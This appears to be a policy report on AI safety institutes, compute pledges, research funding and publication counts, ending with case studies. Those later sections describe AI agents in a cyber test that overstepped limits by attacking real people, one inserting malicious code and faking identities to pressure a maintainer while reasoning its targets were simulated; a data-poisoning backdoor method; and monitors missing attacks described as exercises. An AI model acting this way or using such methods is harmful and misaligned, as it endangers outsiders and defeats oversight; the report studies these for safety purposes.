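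Only a small part of the companies' contributions was reserved for safety research. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. Anthropic contributed access to Claude for researchers working on climate change. Academics could also use Nvidia's and Microsoft's resources for safety projects, so support for this research could exceed OpenAI's $1 million. Credits reserved for safety research let researchers ask a model more questions, but don't necessarily let them inspect its weights or test a version without safeguards.

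Britain's main public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. NVIDIA's *The AI Makers* explains that the public body UK Research and Innovation funded it, so Nvidia was a supplier. Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers that also includes Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. In November 2023 the government said its new safety institute would have priority access to this pool. This is the clearest case of a state buying computers with safety research as one of its stated purposes, although biologists and start-ups use the same machines.

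Nvidia made the largest pledge specifically for safety research. On 14 October 2026, it promised $250 million in computing over five years, at $50 million a year, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The recipients include the Oxford-led BOLD lab, the SOFAIR project led by University College London, and Imperial College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The work is to focus on robotics safety and the security of foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses.

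Koopman (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that the pledge is for computing time at data centres in Britain, not cash. Its value therefore depends on the price Nvidia puts on an hour of computing. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year, roughly a third as many as Isambard-AI has. Academic safety researchers rarely get that much computing, but they will still need money for staff, and the pledge doesn't give them access to any developer's unreleased models.

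Dependence on a supplier could also affect the research itself. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Koopman that researchers who mainly use one company's tools may produce benchmarks that reflect those tools. He wanted UK AISI and DSIT to insist on open publication and to tie the work to the national evaluation agenda. His worry seems reasonable for tests of agent security, which depend heavily on the software around a model. It applies less to research on questions such as whether a model lies, because the answer shouldn't depend much on who made the chip.

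Nvidia sells agent software as well as chips, and alongside the pledge it announced plans to take minority stakes in five British start-ups. Chris Beauchamp, an analyst at the trading firm IG, said the announcements would help build goodwill with governments. A commercial motive doesn't make the computing less useful, but it suggests that the company could lose interest before the five years are over, and the public accounts don't cover what would happen then. In early December the pledge was less than two months old, which is too recent to judge it by publications. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for alignment research, also offers donated computing.

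### What the centres of excellence do

Most centres of excellence train people and help organisations adopt AI. Indonesia's government announced one in July 2025 with the telecoms operator Indosat, the American network company Cisco and Nvidia. The plan included Nvidia chips in Indonesia, a national centre for spotting cyberattacks and digital skills training. Research on harm from AI systems themselves was not a main part of the plan.

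In May 2024, Microsoft promised to help Malaysia's government establish a national AI centre of excellence as part of a $2.2 billion investment in cloud computing and AI. The investment also covered training and cybersecurity. India's government chose health, agriculture, education and sustainable cities as the subjects for its centres at leading universities, and Google later offered the centres $8 million. A centre that builds a tool for diagnosing disease will have to check that the tool works, but that is ordinary product testing rather than safety research.

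Nvidia's collaboration with DSIT, announced in June 2025, gives a better idea of results. It covers AI skills and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. According to Nvidia's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, a year later it had produced test networks at four British universities and two new courses, which Nvidia's training arm taught to people from more than 30 universities. Nvidia's courses have also become part of AI apprenticeships in England. The partners delivered these results faster than Nscale delivered its data centres, but none of the results is safety research. The collaboration also teaches thousands of future engineers to use Nvidia's products, which gives the company a good reason to pay for it.

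The Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi has a remit closer to safety. Microsoft and G42 announced it in February 2025, with support from Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, to promote responsible AI standards and practices in the Middle East and the Global South. "Responsible AI" often covers fairness, privacy and whether a model suits the local culture, as well as preventing harm, so a study by the foundation might or might not count as safety research. G42 also has an interest in the results because it is building Stargate UAE. Publishing a critical evaluation of a model that runs there would be good evidence of the foundation's independence.

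### One data centre against one testing budget

The Loughton project allows a rough comparison with government spending on testing. The declared cost is £2 billion, and UK AISI put its funding in 2025 at about £66 million a year:

£2,000 million ÷ £66 million ≈ 30

One planned data centre would therefore cost as much as 30 years of UK AISI's work, and the whole £31 billion package would cost as much as about 470 years.

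These ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare a one-off cost with an annual one. If the building and its chips lasted five years, Loughton would cost £400 million a year before electricity and staff, or about six times UK AISI's budget. A longer life would reduce the ratio further. Taxpayers fund UK AISI, but companies would pay for most of Loughton and expect to earn the money back from customers, so cancelling the data centre wouldn't have freed £2 billion for safety research.

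Testing also costs much less than construction. Evaluators need skilled staff, access to a model and enough computing to run it many times, but they don't need to train a frontier model. UK AISI couldn't usefully spend £2 billion next year, if only because there aren't enough people to hire. A state with a ratio of 30 could therefore test models better than a state with a ratio of 3.

Most importantly, the £2 billion was only announced, while UK AISI's budget pays salaries. By the time Microsoft left Loughton, the institute had quite possibly spent more on its work than anyone had spent on that site. Comparing the two figures shows much more about what the companies and officials hoped to build than about what they did.

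Nvidia's pledge of $50 million a year is a little over half of UK AISI's annual budget at recent exchange rates. So a donation that is tiny for Nvidia could noticeably change how much safety research British universities can do, and which kinds.

### Testing the case for the deals

Supporters of compute deals argue first that a country needs its own computers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that CoreWeave, Microsoft and Nscale would build and operate "AI factories" in Britain by the end of 2026 to support the country's sovereign AI goals and economic growth. Stargate UK and Loughton won't meet that date. A smaller project by Nscale, BT and Nvidia is going ahead at three existing BT sites, but it provides at most 14 megawatts, 7% of the capacity in the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. Meanwhile, The Next Web reported that Nscale put €695 million into a project in Portugal that is to supply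 66,000 chips to a Microsoft data centre. Judged by whether they gain their own computers, the Emirates have received a good part of what they wanted, while Britain has gained very little from the private deals.

Domestic computers can help safety research, such as when UK AISI tests open-weight models. But they don't help much with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies can keep the models on their own systems regardless of where the data centres are.

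The second argument is that a country with data centres will have more influence over developers. The British record gives little support to this. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it named regulation as one of the conditions that had to be right, and it complained about the unresolved rules on AI and copyright, among other things. A company that can withdraw its investment has bargaining power too. The £31 billion of pledges also didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from considering whether to withhold new models from UK AISI in September 2026. But that isn't a fair test of the argument, because most of the promised data centres didn't exist. The Emirates will be a better test once OpenAI relies on Stargate UAE for a large share of its computing. So far there is no public sign that the Emirati government has asked to test models before release.

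The third argument, that safety researchers will later be able to use the computers, has the best evidence. A government bought Isambard-AI, which is now running. NAIRR, which a public agency runs, has given academics computing time, and Nvidia has promised to donate more to universities. But none of these came from a deal to build data centres for a developer. A developer will normally use such a data centre for its own training runs and paying customers, unless the contract reserves some of it for others.

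Reserving some computing capacity for safety research would leave nearly all of it for other uses. One per cent of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi is 2 megawatts, probably enough to run at least 1,000 modern AI chips, including their cooling. The reported terms of Stargate UAE and Stargate UK don't reserve any capacity for this research.

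## How much safety research has been published

UK AISI publishes much more of its work than CAISI does, so its publications are the best ones to count. Its research page had items on 33 dates in the twelve months to 8 June 2026. The institute's blog overlaps with that page but also carries short evaluations of single models and news about the institute. Each blog post has a summary that usually shows what the researchers worked on and sometimes what they needed from a developer.

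### A year of UK AISI's blog

UK AISI published 50 blog posts between 1 November 2025 and 31 October 2026. Sixteen aren't studies of harm from AI. Three of these announce partnerships with developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs), and four are about cooperation with other governments. The other nine include a review of the year, a grant announcement, an account of the institute's security and two posts on using AI for cyber defence.

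That leaves 34 studies and research tools. In the table below, a study is access-dependent if its summary shows that UK AISI used a model or system that the developer doesn't offer the general public. "Unclear" means the researchers tested frontier or similarly advanced models, but the summary doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could have run the same test. Everything else needed no partnership, including tests of open-weight models, experiments on people and software for other evaluators.

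| Subject | Joint study | Access-dependent | Company-funded | No partnership needed | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Social effects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 0 | 19 | 10 | 34 |

15% of the studies clearly needed a developer's cooperation. If all ten unclear studies did too, the share would be 44%. The true figure is probably between a quarter and a third, because the unclear group includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and UK AISI has often had early access to new models.

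The five access-dependent studies are quite different. In one, the institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In another, it measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. A third study tested the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own AI agents for suspicious behaviour. This is the clearest case of a partnership making research possible, since an outsider can't attack a company's internal monitor without the company's help.

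The fourth study arose from an accident during a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. UK AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The fifth is a report that combines two years of model tests.

Three of the five are alignment research, although alignment makes up less than a third of all the studies. This may be because a researcher can often use the version that customers buy to measure how good a model is at hacking, but needs more help from the developer to find out how the model behaves inside the company that built it.

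The count of joint studies is zero partly because of when the period began. On 9 October 2025, three weeks earlier, UK AISI published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It examined data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the material a model learns from. Starting the count on 1 October would have raised the total to one. The count may also have missed joint studies within the period, because a blog summary may not mention that a developer's employee co-wrote the paper.

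Many of the 19 studies that needed no partnership are substantial. For example, UK AISI analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use and built a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. In the largest study of social effects, described in *How do AI models persuade?*, researchers from the institute and four universities measured how 19 models changed the political views of more than 76,000 people.

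### Studies that are hard to classify

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combines results from tests the institute had been running since November 2023. Some tests were on unreleased models and others on publicly available ones. The table counts the whole report as one access-dependent evaluation because the report's trends would have had gaps without early access. A stricter count would split the report up, but the published trends don't show how much each model contributed.

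Another paper, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), is hard to credit to one group. UK AISI lists it under alignment on its research pages, but it also carries the name of an outside group, Geodesic Research. The paper studies whether a model behaves worse if it was trained on many descriptions of badly behaved AI. Tice and colleagues trained their own fairly small models, so they didn't need a developer's, and they released the models and data. The paper is not in the table because it had no blog post of its own. If it had been included, it would have counted as alignment research that needed no partnership, and UK AISI would have received full credit for work it shared with others.

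The subjects overlap too. One post is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users whatever they say. The table lists it under social effects because the institute's Human Influence team wrote it, but many researchers would call it alignment research. Posts about monitoring AI agents are under alignment because the monitors are meant to catch models doing things that nobody intended.

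Adding the 33 dates on the research page to the 34 studies on the blog would also count a lot of work twice. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. UK AISI's blog post *Investigating models for misalignment* covers the same line of testing.

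### Work that the count misses

Counting blog posts is a crude way to measure research output. UK AISI presented ten papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences (UK AISI, 2025). Some of those papers have no post of their own, and the post about all ten is among the 16 that the table leaves out, because it is a guide to other work. The table also gives a small software tool for deciding when to stop a test the same weight as the persuasion study, which was published in the journal *Science*.

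Safeguards work is probably affected most. It has only two entries, but UK AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse. Some were "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Publishing such a trick before the developer has blocked it would help people who want to misuse the model.

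The number of models tested also gives an idea of how much stays private. According to Beaumont, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. The headlines and summaries on its blog had named five of them, or about one in six, in connection with a particular evaluation: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Claude. However, the trends report used results from the others.

### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

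CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, and NIST announced that some were of advanced models that were still unreleased. It didn't give the number that CAISI had published. At least five reports on particular models are public, one of them from after that date:

| Model | Date | Developer's country | Needed a developer's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with UK AISI | November 2024 | United States | Yes |
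| OpenAI o1, with UK AISI | December 2024 | United States | Yes |
| DeepSeek models | September 2025 | China | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | China | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 2026 | China | No |

If the first four were the only ones published by May 2026, CAISI had released fewer than one in ten of its evaluations. It may have published a few more, such as reports that cover a model only in passing, but even if the total was ten, about three quarters would still be unpublished. The later halt in CAISI's publications can't explain this, because CAISI had finished all of these evaluations by May.

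Under the classification used for UK AISI, two of the five reports are access-dependent and three needed no partnership. None is a joint study with a developer, and none is known to have had company funding. All five mainly evaluate what models can do. CAISI's closest work to alignment research is its post on agents that cheat in tests.

Both reports on American models date from 2024, and the three later reports are about Chinese models. CAISI signed agreements with five American developers and apparently did most of its testing under them, yet its recent reports are mostly about companies with which it has no agreement. Trade secrets and classified testing may explain much of this, since CAISI has no confidentiality agreements with Chinese developers. The American government may also prefer to publicise the weaknesses of its rivals' products.

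The number 40 needs caution too, because it shows that CAISI was busy but not how much it learned. NIST didn't explain what it counts as an evaluation, so it could have counted tests of successive versions of one model separately. The total also includes assessments made after release, some of which may have been short.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025. The fund pays researchers outside the institute, most of whom would otherwise depend on universities and charities. It is the main way developers' money reaches safety research directed by a government.

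The Alignment Project started with over £15 million. In February 2026 new partners added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including the institute itself, public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic funds. Four are large technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Public accounts don't give separate figures for Anthropic and Microsoft, so the companies' total share could be well above a fifth.

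When the fund opened, the UK government promised researchers up to £5 million in computing credits contributed by AWS, so they could run experiments too large for most universities. Grantees can also get advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers, and private investors may back projects that could become businesses.

The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 projects after review by outside experts. Less than 7.5% of applications succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million spread over 60 projects would average £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects.

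The research covers much more than testing existing models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little drive to act on its own as possible. The system also tracks where its information came from and how trustworthy it is.

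Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to investigate questions such as whether making an AI system forget certain things could make it easier to control. Economists have had little reason to study rules that require forgetting before, because people can't reliably forget on command.

A Stanford project is harder to separate from ordinary AI development. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. With theirs, the solutions follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards better-behaved models. The researchers will also test whether a related change makes training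 faster and improves performance. The project counts as alignment research because its main aim is to make models easier to steer, but a developer could use the results just to build a stronger model.

Some of the money also goes through partner countries. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme was funding projects by four Canadians, two of them Amii researchers, as part of the Alignment Project.

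£27 million is a lot of money for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the fund's original size with grants of around $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder. The £27 million is modest for a government, equal to about five months of UK AISI's budget.

No results from the 60 projects have been announced, and the project's main page listed none in August 2026, so nobody can yet judge the fund by its results. The lack of results is unsurprising because the first awards were made public only in February and academic papers often take more than a year.

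Its future is also in doubt. In February the UK government promised, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round would open that summer. By August UK AISI was telling applicants it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute gave no reason. A single round can produce good papers, but researchers are less likely to move into a field, or train students in it, if they can't count on a second grant.

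### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in April 2024. A tester writes a set of tasks and chooses a model. Inspect gives the model the tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line if the test requires them, and continues the exchange for as many steps as necessary. It then grades the answers, sometimes using a second model.

The institute has built several tools around Inspect. In November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made tests, and in August 2025 a kit for running AI agents in closed environments where they can't do damage. ControlArena, released in October 2025, helps researchers study "control", which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to misbehave. Inspect Scout helps testers search agents' long transcripts, and optstop ends a test once its result is precise enough, so that evaluators can use their computing time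 on questions that are still open.

These tools make results easier to check. If two institutes run the same tasks through the same program, a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the models than from how each institute set up its test. A small institute can also start testing without spending a year writing software.

It is less clear how widely evaluators have adopted the institute's tools. Beaumont wrote that governments, companies and academics around the world use them, and called them the most widely used government-backed tools. He didn't name users or give figures, and few governments have released such tools, so these could rank first without having many users. Inspect is still a good example of safety research that doesn't need a partnership to benefit developers. A company can download the program without signing an agreement or even telling UK AISI.

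### Institutes in other countries

Outside Britain and the United States, most government institutes are smaller or newer, and they have published more guidance than test results. The table gives examples of each institute's public work and the companies it works with.

| Country or body | Examples of public output | Company partners |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guides to safety evaluation and adversarial testing, 2024 | Anthropic, through a 2025 memorandum |
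| Singapore | Joint tests of AI agents with other institutes, 2025 | No testing deal identified |
| South Korea | Joint tests of AI agents; host of a 2026 meeting on evaluation methods | Korean companies, through a national consortium |
| Canada | Research grants, including some through the Alignment Project | Cohere |
| France | Research cooperation between the state institute Inria and UK AISI | No testing deal identified |
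| India | Grants for university projects, such as deepfake detection | No testing deal identified |
| Australia | Co-funding of the Alignment Project | Anthropic, through the 2026 memorandum |
| EU AI Office | Code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, 2025 | Developers that signed the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic |

None of the eight bodies is known to have published a study that needed a developer's unreleased model. Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator. Developers deal with it because of European law, so its contacts with them aren't partnerships in the usual sense.

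Much of the institutes' cooperation is with one another. In May 2026 UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work on good practice in evaluation and share their findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety a month later. These pacts are not testing agreements, though they are easy to confuse because both use much the same language about access and collaboration. To test an unreleased Claude model, for example, the Australian institute would still need Anthropic's permission, or a British contract with Anthropic that allowed sharing.

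The April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States went further than most, covering joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models. It has led to at least three published evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3. The two governments tested the first two models before release, which required the developers' cooperation, but they could have tested Kimi K3 without it.

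A wider group of institutes now works together as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise in which institutes tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The network has also met to compare evaluation methods, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. Exercises like these help new institutes learn how to test models, which they will need to know if a developer offers them early access to one.

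## What experiments made possible by the partnerships found

The October 2025 data poisoning study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute is useful for examining what the research found and whether it needed a partnership, which publication totals don't show. It is useful because staff from all three organisations ran experiments for it and recorded who did what.

### How many documents it takes to poison a model

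Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker could plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be safer in practice, because developers train them on more text and an attacker could not plausibly plant 0.1% of a very large dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs a percentage of the text or only a certain number of documents.

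The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

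The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, after the trigger. An increase of 50 means noticeably worse text, and by the end of training the increases were above 200.

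Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor on Pythia, a family of freely available models. This one made a model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data. The same was true of fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In that test, the backdoor made an open Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding a hundred times as much clean data hardly changed how often the attack worked.

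The study shows that, at least for these behaviours and model sizes, the threat from poisoned documents shouldn't be measured as a percentage of the training data. It doesn't establish that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot, because 13 billion parameters is small compared with frontier models and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A backdoor that made an agent sabotage its work under particular conditions might need many more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and earlier work on that question was inconclusive. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

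According to the paper's statement of contributions, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI did most of the work on Pythia and fine-tuning, partly on publicly funded computers. So the idea seems to have come from the public side, and a company researcher then tested it at scale.

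None of this required privileged access. The researchers built their own models or used ones that anybody could download, apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. Anthropic contributed people and probably the computing for the 72 models, and it is possible to estimate how much computing that was. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

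One 13-billion-parameter model: 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

All 72 models: about 2.5 × 10²³ operations

A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 175,000 hours for this. That would cost roughly half a million dollars at $3 an hour, and would take about a day and a half on all of Isambard-AI. The British government could have afforded the study without Anthropic, so the partnership wasn't indispensable, though it may well have made the study quicker and better because Anthropic's staff know how to train models.

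### The July 2026 incident

Access mattered much more in UK AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5, which followed an accident during testing. In July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet since 25 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

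In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was alert.

The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often it behaves this way. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and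 used.

UK AISI's own choices made the incident possible. As a trusted partner, it could switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, and it had done so to measure the models' full abilities. It also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

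UK AISI published its account on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely and said it would investigate too. Five days earlier, the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests after an outside evaluator misconfigured the environment, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts.

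The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before restarting, the institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and rethought how it designs them, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, the institute announced that it could resume most evaluation activity. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult cyber range by early December, so it was evidently testing hacking skills again by then.

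The two-month pause was long, given that developers release new models every few weeks. But it was easier to defend than continuing, because the institute had just learned that its safety arrangements relied on the models behaving well.

### Did Mythos 5 believe its targets were simulated?

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken a real maintainer for a character in the exercise. If so, the fault would lie mostly in the design of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

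A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it occasionally writes a summary of its work and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet so that it couldn't hurt anybody. Separately, starting from the same summaries, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

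After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but this didn't change its behaviour. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack to the model's own summary, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. It also isn't the rate at which Mythos 5 would disobey a user, because a user would normally put the instruction in the prompt.

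Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued an attack that, when asked, they described as harmful to real people. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The measured size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

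The reasons that Mythos 5 gave are the most revealing part of the study. Asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he or she was simulated and supported this with arguments that don't work. Järviniemi and colleagues drew up a list of 15 such arguments and counted them:

- In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted target. Many human programmers use such assistants.
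- In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the designers must have put the maintainer there. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.
- In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake environment. Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is finishing the assigned task. In one experiment, they asked Mythos 5 after every step whether the maintainer was simulated. It said yes more often as the task went on, although the evidence for this hadn't grown stronger.

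One reason to be careful with this result is that cyber exercises usually are simulated, so a model can reasonably start from that assumption, even if it then defends it badly. The counts also come mainly from answers to direct questions, although a preliminary look at the model's private reasoning found similar patterns. Finally, the researchers used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify the results. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but they are unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern.

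Many of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did contain such reasoning ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

### The same behaviour in a hundred new scenarios

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated cyber challenges and gave them to eight models. They recorded how far each model went towards attacking somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down in runs where it didn't.

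| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
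| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret some of the percentages. GPT-5.5 never delivered anything, mostly because it couldn't find a way to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 4.8 hit a limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might also have scored higher with more time.

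Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models did better because they were better aligned or because they suspected a test. If they suspected a test, they might behave differently in real use.

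GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and the researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model describes its surroundings as fake. Such descriptions can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 described a real person as fake.

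This matters for developers whose monitors read an agent's reasoning, because a monitor may fail to flag an attack that the reasoning describes as a harmless exercise. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of the similar incidents it had disclosed in July.

### What the access to Mythos 5 made possible

Six UK AISI employees wrote the investigation, so it is an access-dependent study and not a joint one. They used the models' full written reasoning, whereas some of their other runs had only summaries, and ran every model with its cyber classifiers off. An ordinary customer can't do this. They needed OpenAI's cooperation as well as Anthropic's, because three of the eight models in the larger evaluation were OpenAI's.

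UK AISI and Anthropic also agreed on who could read the records of the incident. A few researchers on each side read the full records, and a larger group read versions with sensitive details removed. Each side then published its own analysis on 23 October. UK AISI is sharing the material with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

The institute contributed a record of Mythos 5 misbehaving on computers outside Anthropic and an analysis of it by people who don't work for the company, neither of which Anthropic could have produced alone. The published result is unflattering to a partner's product, which is better evidence of the institute's independence than any clause in a memorandum. But the institute also had an interest in showing that its own test design wasn't the only cause of the misbehavior.

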